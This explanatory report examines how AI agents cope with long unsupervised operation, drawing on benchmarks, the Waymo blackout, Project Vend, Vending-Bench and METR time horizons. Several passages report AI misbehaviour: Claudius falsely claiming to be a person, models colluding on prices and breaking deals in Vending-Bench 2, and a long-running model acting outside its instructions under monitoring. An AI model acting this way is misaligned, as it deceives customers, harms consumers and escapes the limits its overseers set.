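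Two of the results limit what an operator should expect. Training with a different algorithm, ECHO, on ordinary tasks alone led to 26.3% success on changed tasks, so training in changed environments is not the only way to improve. On TB-Lite, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same program had generated the changes for training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to handle AGNI's kinds of change, but not how it would cope with other kinds. Singh and colleagues caution that their results do not establish reliable adaptation to several changes at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended deployment.

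### Keeping notes current across tasks

Once the shop agent has worked out the new case size, it still has to find any note that gives the old one. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ReScopeBench, a set of 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, including cinema booking, hospital appointments and a warehouse robot. In each application, the agent does 16, 24 or 32 tasks in order, with a fresh conversation for each task. At 26 points across the applications, something changes without notice.

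The designers distinguish *structural experience*, which concerns where things are and how they are connected, from *rule experience*, which concerns what the environment permits or requires. For the shop agent, the web address of the crisps page is structural, and the supplier's minimum order is a rule. A change usually invalidates only one of the two. If the page moves, a good agent corrects the address in its notes and leaves the minimum order unchanged.

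Every model did each series of tasks twice. In one version it kept its memory, skills and searchable history from task to task, and in the other the researchers cleared them after every task. Limits on queries and actions made it costly to look everything up again. Huang and colleagues used seven measures, all from 0 to 100. Two of them, structural coverage and rule coverage, give the share of each kind of experience that the agent's notes state correctly, averaged over all the tasks. Structural coverage was the higher of the two for 17 of the 20 models. The other five measures are:

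- The average task score without saved experience.
- The average task score with saved experience.
- The score on the first task that each change affects, with saved experience.
- *Update coverage*, the share of the new facts and rules that the agent's notes state correctly after that first task.
- *Recovery timeliness*, which rewards an agent for getting its notes fully right sooner. They must contain all the new information and everything still valid that the agent had recorded before.

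If there are L tasks from a change until the next one, and the notes are first fully right after task k of those, recovery timeliness is

$$100\times\frac{L-k+1}{L}$$

In a period of eight tasks, an agent scores 100 if its notes are complete after the first task, 75 if they are complete only after the third, and 0 if they are never complete. The table shows seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Task score without experience | Task score with experience | First task after a change | Update coverage | Recovery timeliness |
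|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.8 | 54.7 | 30.1 | 17.5 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Saved experience helped all 20 models, raising their average task score from about 18 to about 60. That is a large gain for a method that changes only text files. Its size depends partly on the limits the researchers chose, since an agent with unlimited queries could have found the same facts again each time.

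No model recorded more than 37.63% of the necessary updates after the first affected task. That figure overstates the agents' carelessness, because one task does not always reveal everything that has changed. In an application that files documents, Huang and colleagues followed 122 changed items across the 20 models, all of them items whose old values the agents had recorded correctly. By the end of the first affected task, the agents had looked up 21 of these items and recorded 13 correctly. Three tasks later, they had looked up 118, and their notes were right for 92. Their notes on the other 26 were still wrong or incomplete, even though they had seen the new values.

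Agents were better at keeping old knowledge than at correcting it. In 487 cases where a model had known the relevant facts before a change, its notes contained 21% of the replacement facts after one affected task and 65% after four. Over the same period, the notes kept 88% to 91% of what was still true. Obsolete notes are therefore a bigger concern for an agent's owner than lost ones, at least over a few tasks.

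A correct update may also not last. Of 1,520 completed updates that the researchers could follow for two more tasks, about 10% became incomplete again. Qwen3.8-Max recorded a set of new identifiers and dropped them two tasks later. A smaller Qwen model wrote the new identifiers in its memory file but left the old ones in a skill. An agent with two contradictory notes may act correctly for weeks, depending on which file it uses.

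### Why a task score can mislead

A task score doesn't show whether an agent has corrected its notes or only completed that day's task. Suppose the web page for ordering crisps moves. One agent finds the new page and places the order but leaves the old address in its notes. Another replaces the whole entry and deletes the minimum order by mistake. A third corrects only the address. All three get full marks that evening, but only the third has correct and complete notes for the next one.

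Good notes do not guarantee a good score either. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to correct four medical records with a budget of 17 units. Each correction used 2 units and each check of a record used 5. All the models in the comparison had already saved everything they needed, though GPT-5.4 and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro also had a warning in their notes that one record might be inactive. GPT-5.4 used 15 units checking three records, which left enough for only one correction. Doubao checked only the doubtful record and made all four corrections, using 13 units in total. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes, checked nothing and made all four corrections with 8 units.

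In this instance, trusting the notes took the fewest steps because the notes were right. An agent cannot confirm that without checking, and two checks would have made it impossible to finish. Doubao's choice seems the best general policy, since it checked the one assumption there was a specific reason to doubt. The shop agent faces the same choice whenever it has 150 steps and several hundred remembered facts.

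Across two of the applications, agents completed 95.3% of requests when their notes contained all the relevant information and 71.3% when some was missing. The comparison matched requests by task and model, but the requests could still differ in difficulty.

In one successful correction, GPT-5.5 had saved six details for delivering a certain document, including the identifier of the destination folder. The folder then changed. On its next attempt, the agent received an error and saved a warning that the old details might be out of date. Two tasks later, it looked up the current folder and delivery policy, replaced the outdated identifier, and kept the other five details. It then used the corrected note for five more deliveries without looking anything up.

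GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, also judged whether the notes were right. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with about 99% of its decisions, but both come from OpenAI, so they may make some of the same errors. Each model did each series only once per condition, so small differences between models are unreliable.

### When earlier work gets in the way

In ReScopeBench, facts the agent learned earlier usually answer the current question. Experience is less directly useful in research, where each problem needs its own solution. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, allowing 30 minutes for most problems. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, and another started afresh every time. Two other benchmarks from 2026, Continual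 Learning Bench and AgentCL, also present tasks in sequence, but in this study every task was a search in which the agent could submit many solutions.

The researchers measured the final result, the first valid solution and the speed of the search. They measured speed by averaging the agent's best score so far over the full time. If an agent goes from 0 to 80 after 5 minutes and never improves, its average over 30 minutes is about 67. An agent that makes the same jump after 15 minutes averages 40, even though both finish with 80. The table shows how much better the persistent copy did, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

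| Agent's model | Final result | First solution | Search speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

All five persistent agents searched faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better results. On average, the persistent copies led by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 at the deadline. They led mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner, about nine minutes sooner for Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues measured time from the first valid solution and counted only improvement over its score, the persistent copies did worse for every agent. Old code and habits helped the agents start, but there is no sign that they improved the later search.

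Some of the failures resemble the stale notes in ReScopeBench. Agents applied a lesson from an earlier problem too broadly, or replaced a sound solution with one that fit the practice data by chance. In a separate test on one series, each agent wrote cards that recorded its findings, the evidence for them and the conditions under which they held. Very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to stay with a weaker type of model. Cards from an unrelated series improved the final results of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about as much as relevant ones did, which suggests that part of the benefit came from something other than the findings. Most of these comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

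An agent's choice of what to save also matters. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) discusses Continual-ARC, a test in which small visual puzzles come back later with new inputs. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, the Hermes harness loaded a saved skill on nearly all of 175 return visits, but the skills contained only general advice. What the harnesses saved unprompted reduced the cost of solving a puzzle by at most 1.7 points. When instructed to keep one working program for each puzzle, the agents eliminated between 17% and 62% of the cost that learning could avoid.

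In ReScopeBench, the same model and harness gained 34 points from saved experience. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues told their agents to save structure in memory and rules in skills. The tasks also differ, and a folder's address is easier to write down than a way of solving a puzzle. An agent may not learn if its owner switches on the harness's memory without telling the agent how to use it.

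Old work can also make an agent less thorough. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data-analysis sessions and found that they took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early in it. They increasingly relied on results they had already computed, which makes an early mistake harder to catch. Clearing the agent's working state partway through helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the same scores they then compared. A fresh start still plausibly helps most when the saved state contains an error.

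Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes "No Reset", a study by Romain Froger and colleagues that turned two established tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sessions in which conversations, files and earlier errors carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sessions. Training on sequences of tasks instead of single ones made agents more reliable, including on other kinds of task. Voss gives no effect sizes, and the paper was still under review in December 2026. The direction of the results fits the argument about resets in training, because an agent that starts every practice attempt with a clean folder never practises dealing with mistakes it made in earlier tasks.

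### Whether notes and longer contexts can replace new weights

If agents could learn everything they need from text, nobody would have to solve the problems of forgetting and lost plasticity. People in the field disagree about how far this is possible. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts how the dispute became public in 2025. In June, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. In August, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method.

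The two sides partly mean different things by a solution. Douglas's prediction is hard to score because there is no agreed test for "satisfying", and an agent that keeps good notes might satisfy one employer but not another. Transformer also describes designs that blur the distinction, such as Google's Titans, which keeps the main model frozen and attaches a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens.

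In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel answers the objection that a model would not need new weights if its context could hold the six months of experience that a new employee may need to become useful. First, Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones, which suggests that skill over short periods does not automatically extend to long ones. Second, what a model learns in one session is lost to every other session. Third, Patel argues that a store of text that grows without limit is impractical, whereas human learning compresses experience, which helps people generalise.

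Over six months, the agent in the shop would depend heavily on compression. Transformer gives the longest contexts as 1 to 2 million tokens. At 400,000 tokens an evening, the agent would fill 2 million in five evenings, and six months would take about 73 million. A 500-token summary of each evening would need only 91,000 tokens for the six months, which fits easily. But the agent has to decide each evening what to include. If it leaves out the number of bags in a case because that number has never changed, the summaries won't help it notice when the number does change.

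For facts about a particular workplace, the evidence favours Amodei and Douglas. ReScopeBench's agents more than tripled their average score with saved text alone, and in AGNI, a single sentence in the context describing what had changed recovered most of the agents' loss. A note can also take effect the same evening, whereas a careful weight update can take weeks, and a person can read a note and delete it.

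The evidence on habits favours Patel and Sutskever. Xia and colleagues' office agent almost never edited files without error when it had only written instructions, but it improved substantially after fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues asked their model for labelled actions, which helped more than twice as much when the model had trained with the request as when the request only appeared in its instructions. Telling an agent to diagnose an error before retrying does not seem to ensure that it will. However, this training took place in environments that developers could copy and replay, and Patel says most real work cannot offer that kind of practice.

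Weight updates would not correct the failures that ReScopeBench found in the notes. An agent that does not realise its note is wrong would also have no correct example to train on, and training on its own records could embed the old error in its weights. Qin and colleagues warn that one false assumption or malicious file in a persistent workspace can affect many later tasks. Such a file could do more lasting harm if the agent trained on it, because nobody can delete a sentence from its weights.

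None of these experiments compares the two methods directly. A fair comparison would give two copies of an agent the same months of work, let one only keep notes and the other also update its weights, and then change the environment without warning. The tests are also short. ReScopeBench's longest series has 32 tasks, about a month of evenings for the shop agent, and Qin and colleagues' series last a few hours. Patel's argument is about what a worker learns in six months, and none of these tests lasts that long.

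## What has happened when systems were left running

Longer records exist for simple forecasting models, driverless taxis and a few small shops run by language models. These records are hard to compare because each operator counted different things and most of the systems had more human help than a reader would guess from their headline figures.

### How forecasting models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how the error of ordinary forecasting models changes when nobody retrains them. They trained four standard kinds of model (a linear regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a neural network) on each of 32 sets of dated records from hospitals, airports, weather stations and the stock market, which gave 128 pairs of model and data. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they chose a random date, trained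 the model on the year before it, and tested the model on records from days or months later. They divided the later squared error by the squared error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means that the squared error doubled.

In 91% of the pairs, the models got worse with age, though this figure doesn't measure how much worse. Some models stayed accurate for several years. Others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors grew, so an operator who monitored only the typical error would have missed the change.

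The researchers had excluded any records in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly, and they sometimes saw one model fail while another stayed accurate on the same data. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. This is slightly overstated, because a frozen model always produces the same output for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the data change, even if the change isn't visible on a chart. But the comparison does show that how much harm a change causes depends heavily on the model.

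Suppose a shop's weekly sales of crisps rise from 100 to 150 bags over a training period of 50 weeks, with random variation of about 10 bags. A random forest predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it can never forecast much more than 150, while a linear model extends the trend. Each model stays accurate only if its assumption about growth holds. If growth continues for another 30 weeks, the forest's forecast is 30 bags too low and its squared error is ten times the original, while the linear model is as accurate as before. If growth stops at 160 bags, then after 30 weeks the forest's forecast is 10 bags too low, with twice the original squared error, and the linear model's is 20 bags too high, with five times the original.

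A sudden failure usually involves a threshold, either in the world or in the model. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review of machine learning in radiology, lists new imaging equipment and changing patient groups among the causes of decay. A hospital that replaces its scanner changes every image on the same day, whereas its patient population ages gradually. But gradual change can also cause a sudden failure, because a neural network may be accurate while its inputs stay within the range it trained on, then give wildly wrong answers slightly beyond it. That could explain why one of Vela and colleagues' neural networks failed after an accurate year while a linear model on the same records did not, though they leave the cause open.

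The length of the training record also matters. The errors of a neural network trained on three months of weather data rose and fell with the seasons, and peaked higher than those of the same network trained on a full year.

All these deployments were simulations on old records. Nobody acted on the forecasts, and the researchers could see each decline because they already knew the right answers. An operator who learns the answers late or never could not track declines this way. Vela and colleagues point out that routine retraining needs a signal to start it, a reliable automatic procedure and a constant supply of recent correct answers. They add that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining. An operator with a few years of records can at least repeat the experiment on them before choosing a model, and pick one whose performance declines slowly.

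### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the helpers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

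This account of the day's main events comes from two filings with the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) and the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

- 12:00: The first traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- 14:20: Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way for other crews.
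- About 15:00: Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power.
- About 17:00: Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level.
- 17:14: An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late.
- 17:55: Waymo suspends its taxi service.
- 18:00 to 20:00: The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day.

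Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to continue without outside help, though Waymo cautions that this total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In its account of a March 2026 hearing, the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to collect at least 63 cars. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably confusing stops with cars, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000.

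The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved a car blocking a bus or tram, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car, while the SFMTA found records of at least four and believes that busy staff left many others unrecorded.

### How one change can stop hundreds of cars

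A fleet can share a small group of helpers because its cars normally need help at unrelated times. Suppose 20 helpers can each handle one request a minute. If 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, about seven requests arrive each minute. More than 20 almost never arrive in the same minute, so hardly any car has to wait.

Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask for help after each half-hour of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 1,600 requests an hour. Cars therefore collect at the junctions until only 600 are moving, because 600 cars send exactly the 1,200 requests that the helpers can handle. The other 200 are stationary at any given moment, and each waits about ten minutes. If the cars need help after every 15 minutes of driving, 500 of them are stationary and each waits 25 minutes. The helpers could have coped with almost three times the normal rate of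 requests without long delays, but a fourfold increase stops a quarter of the fleet. (These numbers are invented. Waymo has not published its rate of requests that evening.)

The real situation was worse than this simple model. A stopped car blocks other cars, some of which then need help too. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Axios reports that the power cut also disrupted the mobile networks that connect the cars to their helpers. A company also cannot easily bring cars back to depots that have no electricity.

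The assumption that failed was that helpers could answer promptly, not an assumption about the traffic lights. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. As the fleet grew, a large power cut could produce more requests at once, but nothing visibly failed until a large power cut happened. A test with a single car at a dark junction would not have found the problem, because that car would have received a prompt answer.

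Waymo's hotline for first responders, a different part of the same system, had shown problems months earlier. On 8 June 2025, the city's emergency dispatchers had to call it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. During the December power cut, they made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, and one member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

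Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and its staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company can now also send an instruction to the fleet so that cars at dark lights don't have to ask a helper. This removes the queue during power cuts. But a mistaken instruction would affect every car that received it, and the change wouldn't help if a different event, such as an earthquake, made hundreds of cars ask about something else.

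### How much help the fleet needs on an ordinary day

Waymo's taxis are also among the longest-running robots that work without a person on board, and they still use remote help. In a post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles providing over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week. That is one helper for about 43 vehicles. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or at most one minute and 46 seconds per ride and one hour per 340 miles.

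This is an upper limit on the average, because helpers spend part of their time waiting for requests. It also omits the roadside crews, the hotline staff and the firefighters who move cars. The number of interventions per ride or per mile would be a better measure of autonomy. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies, including Waymo, how often people intervene. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many remote operators it has per vehicle or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

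An average is a poor guide to the worst hour. Waymo's helpers may have had plenty of spare capacity that week, but it did not help the ambulance on Saturday evening.

### Project Vend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, have tried something close to the shop agent in real life. In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The shop ran for one month, according to The Decoder. Claudius was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with tools for searching the web, keeping notes, changing prices and talking to customers. According to Anthropic, it chose the stock and set the prices, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent, so it never dealt with an independent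 supplier.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius, the AI model running the shop, said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. From 31 March to 1 April 2025, it claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver products. It then returned to normal, for reasons Anthropic does not fully understand.

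The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and ran for several months. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business expanded to New York and London and that weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive. This agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credit, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Since both agents used the same model, they shared many weaknesses.

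The table separates errors that followed a change in the shop's circumstances from errors of judgement when nothing relevant had changed.

| What happened | Had anything changed? | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold cola for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free | No | Nobody. A customer pointed it out, but Claudius carried on |
| It announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days | No | Nobody at the time |
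| Staff started asking for metal cubes, and it sold them below cost | Yes, the demand was new | Anthropic and Andon Labs, by giving it better tools |
| It was ready to agree a fixed price for a large future delivery of onions | No. The law against such contracts dates from 1958 | A member of staff |
| It offered someone a job as a security guard for less than the minimum wage | No | A member of staff |
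| It accepted an unsupported claim about votes and announced that an employee was the new chief executive | No | The people running the experiment |

In this experiment, poor judgement caused trouble long before a failed assumption could. Only the error with the metal cubes followed a change, and Claudius did respond to the new demand. But it then quoted prices without checking costs, which would have lost money on any product.

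This does not mean that changes are harmless. Anthropic reported the most striking incidents, so its account may omit less memorable changes, such as a gradual rise in a supplier's prices. Andon Labs also controlled the supply in the first phase, which shielded the agent from the kind of change that troubles the shop agent most. ReScopeBench's agents did face unannounced changes, and they were slow to correct their notes.

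People helped a great deal in both phases. In the second phase, Claudius still could not make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase. Staff delivered goods, stacked shelves and got the agents out of awkward deals. They also kept changing the instructions and tools, which counts as human repair. The better results therefore came from newer models, better tools and continued maintenance together. Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, who gradually lost interest in tricking the agent. Anthropic brought in *Wall Street Journal* reporters to try instead, and they found creative ways to get free goods.

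Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original idea as a business with no human input. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions for the seven vending machines the company had installed by then, but the company helped with ordering and restocking on request, for a fee. Charging for help is useful because the help then appears in the accounts.

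In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco with $100,000 and a three-year lease, and put an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that within two weeks Luna had hired staff, but had also made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. With a three-year lease, the experiment may last long enough for suppliers, prices and rules to change, but two weeks of news coverage is too little to tell how Luna will handle those changes.

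### Vending-Bench

In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for one simulated year with no human help. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries can arrive late. A model's score is its average result over five runs. Each run produces many millions of tokens, far more than fits in a model's context, so the agent has to run the business from incomplete records.

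The latest published results, from August 2026, come from a version in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Each model's balance depends on how the others behave, so it cannot be compared with a score from the single-player version.

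These results are better evidence of endurance than Project Vend in one respect, because nobody repairs the agent during the year. Any mistake in its records stays until the agent corrects it. But the year contains only the kinds of disruption that Andon Labs programmed. A high balance shows that an agent can run a business through a long series of decisions and expected setbacks. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could handle changes nobody planned for. The price agreement is another reason for caution about the balance, because an agent could raise its score through conduct that would get a real shop owner prosecuted.

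### What METR's time horizon measures

The most widely cited measure of how long AI agents can work is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time that people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task about six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time, t. It can be written as

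$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where h is the 50% time horizon and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent only a few.

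Measured time horizons have risen quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the first phase of Project Vend, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR has since charted Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly every task in a set, the results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The Mythos figure is therefore best read as a lower limit, and such measurements cannot be used to rank two models above 16 hours.

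Even a reliable horizon value is a poor guide to months of service, partly because succeeding half the time is a low standard. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only at tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less. This figure is an extrapolation from the curve, since METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks. On the same curve, if an order takes the owner half an hour, the model would get it right 96% of the time, which means about 12 wrong orders over 300 evenings.

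Those 12 errors might not be spread evenly over all shops. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 96% success rate could mean that the agent makes a mistake on one evening in 25 at every shop, or that it works perfectly in 24 shops and never works in the 25th. The second possibility is less dangerous for long unsupervised running, because an owner can find out within a week whether the agent works in their shop.

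METR also defines a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so ten months of ordering would not count as a ten-month task. The shop is difficult mostly because of how one evening affects the next, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

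A model that can work for longer will not necessarily keep to its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a long-running model that had acted outside its instructions during internal use, and reported that the company had added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

A long horizon does show that a model can complete a substantial piece of work in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones. That is useful when an assumption fails. Suppose the supplier replaces its ordering system, and a programmer would need four hours to connect the shop to the new one. With k equal to 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed in 20% of attempts and one with a 12-hour horizon in 75%, so the second would leave fewer such repairs to a person. But METR gives its agents each task as a written instruction with a clear test of success.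 The shop agent would have to discover that it needed a repair and decide for itself whether the repair had worked.

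## What long unsupervised operation would require

An agent that finds and repairs a problem without help needs several abilities besides skill at the repair. It would need most of them if two things happened to the shop in the same week.

### A closed supplier and a banned drink

Suppose the supplier goes out of business one Monday night and leaves its website running. On Tuesday a law banning drinks with a certain sweetener takes effect, and the shop has 60 cans of one such drink on display. The owner is abroad and reads messages every two days.

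The agent first has to notice that the supplier has closed. The website still accepts orders, so the earliest sign is a missed delivery. Suppose this supplier misses one delivery in 50 for ordinary reasons, and suppliers close about once in 1,500 evenings, or every four years. The chance that the supplier has closed is then only about 3% after one missed delivery, a little over 60% after two in a row, and about 99% after three. (This treats ordinary misses as independent, which would be wrong in a week of heavy snow.) Sales won't reveal the ban, because customers keep buying the drink. The agent can learn of it only from outside the shop, for instance from a government notice that someone has arranged for it to read.

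A missing delivery has several possible causes, so the agent has to find out which assumption failed. The lorry may have broken down, the bank may have blocked the payment, or the supplier may have suspended the account over an old invoice. The agent can check the payment, phone the depot and look the company up in a public register. It also has to avoid linking two events just because they happened close together. If it reads about the ban on Tuesday and sees no lorry on Wednesday, it might conclude that the supplier is sorting out its stock and will deliver tomorrow.

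While the agent is uncertain, it should limit the harm it can do. It should stop paying for goods that may never arrive, and ask whoever is at the till to move the cans to the back room, even if it isn't sure the law covers that brand. If the shop sells 12 cans a day at a profit of 50p each, removing them for two days loses £12. If the fine is £2,000, moving them is worthwhile if the chance that the ban applies is above 0.6%. The agent can act on such weak evidence because moving the cans, unlike pouring them away, is easy to undo.

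The system then needs better evidence, which it can get by placing a £40 trial order with another supplier. The order shows whether goods arrive on time and how many bags a case holds, and if it goes wrong, the shop loses £40 instead of £400.

The results have to change the agent's plans as well as its records. If the new supplier delivers only on Tuesdays and Fridays, the agent has to order up to four days' milk at once, which affects fridge space. But most of what it knew is still true, including how much milk customers buy on a Saturday. Replacing some knowledge and keeping the rest is hard even in simple worlds. Meinert and colleagues describe a test called LoCA, which changes the reward in one part of a simulated world and checks whether an agent adjusts its plans for places it doesn't revisit. A simple linear method succeeded, but two well-known neural systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2,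 adapted poorly. With a large store of past experience, they kept learning from outdated records. When researchers cleared the store, the networks forgot what they had learned about places they no longer visited.

The agent should also check that its goal still makes sense. The new supplier charges 15% more, so keeping the shelves full no longer fits the weekly budget. The agent also has to stop or ask at the right times. For example, it should text the owner, which takes a minute, before signing a 12-month contract with the new supplier that could cost thousands of pounds.

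### The evidence for each ability

Researchers have some evidence for each of these abilities, but most of it comes from short tasks, often with a single change at a time.

| Ability | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | GPT-5.5 recognised that something was unusual in 80.6% of Singh and colleagues' changed tasks | Changes that leave no trace in what the agent observes, such as the ban |
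| Find the failed assumption | GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of the same runs | Several changes at once, with misleading coincidences |
| Limit harm while uncertain | Waymo's taxis pull over when they leave their operating conditions | A safe action for conditions nobody listed, which still works when hundreds of systems need it together |
| Gather evidence | Agents in Huang and colleagues' tests looked up 118 of 122 changed items within four tasks | Judging when an expensive or risky experiment is worth its cost |
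| Revise the model and plan | The same agents' notes were right for 92 of the 122 items | Corrections that last: about 10% of completed updates became incomplete again within two tasks |
| Keep what is still valid | Notes kept 88% to 91% of what was still true over four tasks | The same result over months, and for changes to a network's weights |
| Check the goal | Some methods that Meinert and colleagues review adapt when a person supplies new preferences | An agent that notices a goal no longer fits and leaves the decision to its owner |
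| Stop or ask | GLM 5.3 broke a rule in at most 1% of Lee and colleagues' runs | Reliability across models, which averaged 32% when the rule was in a document, and judgement where no rule exists |

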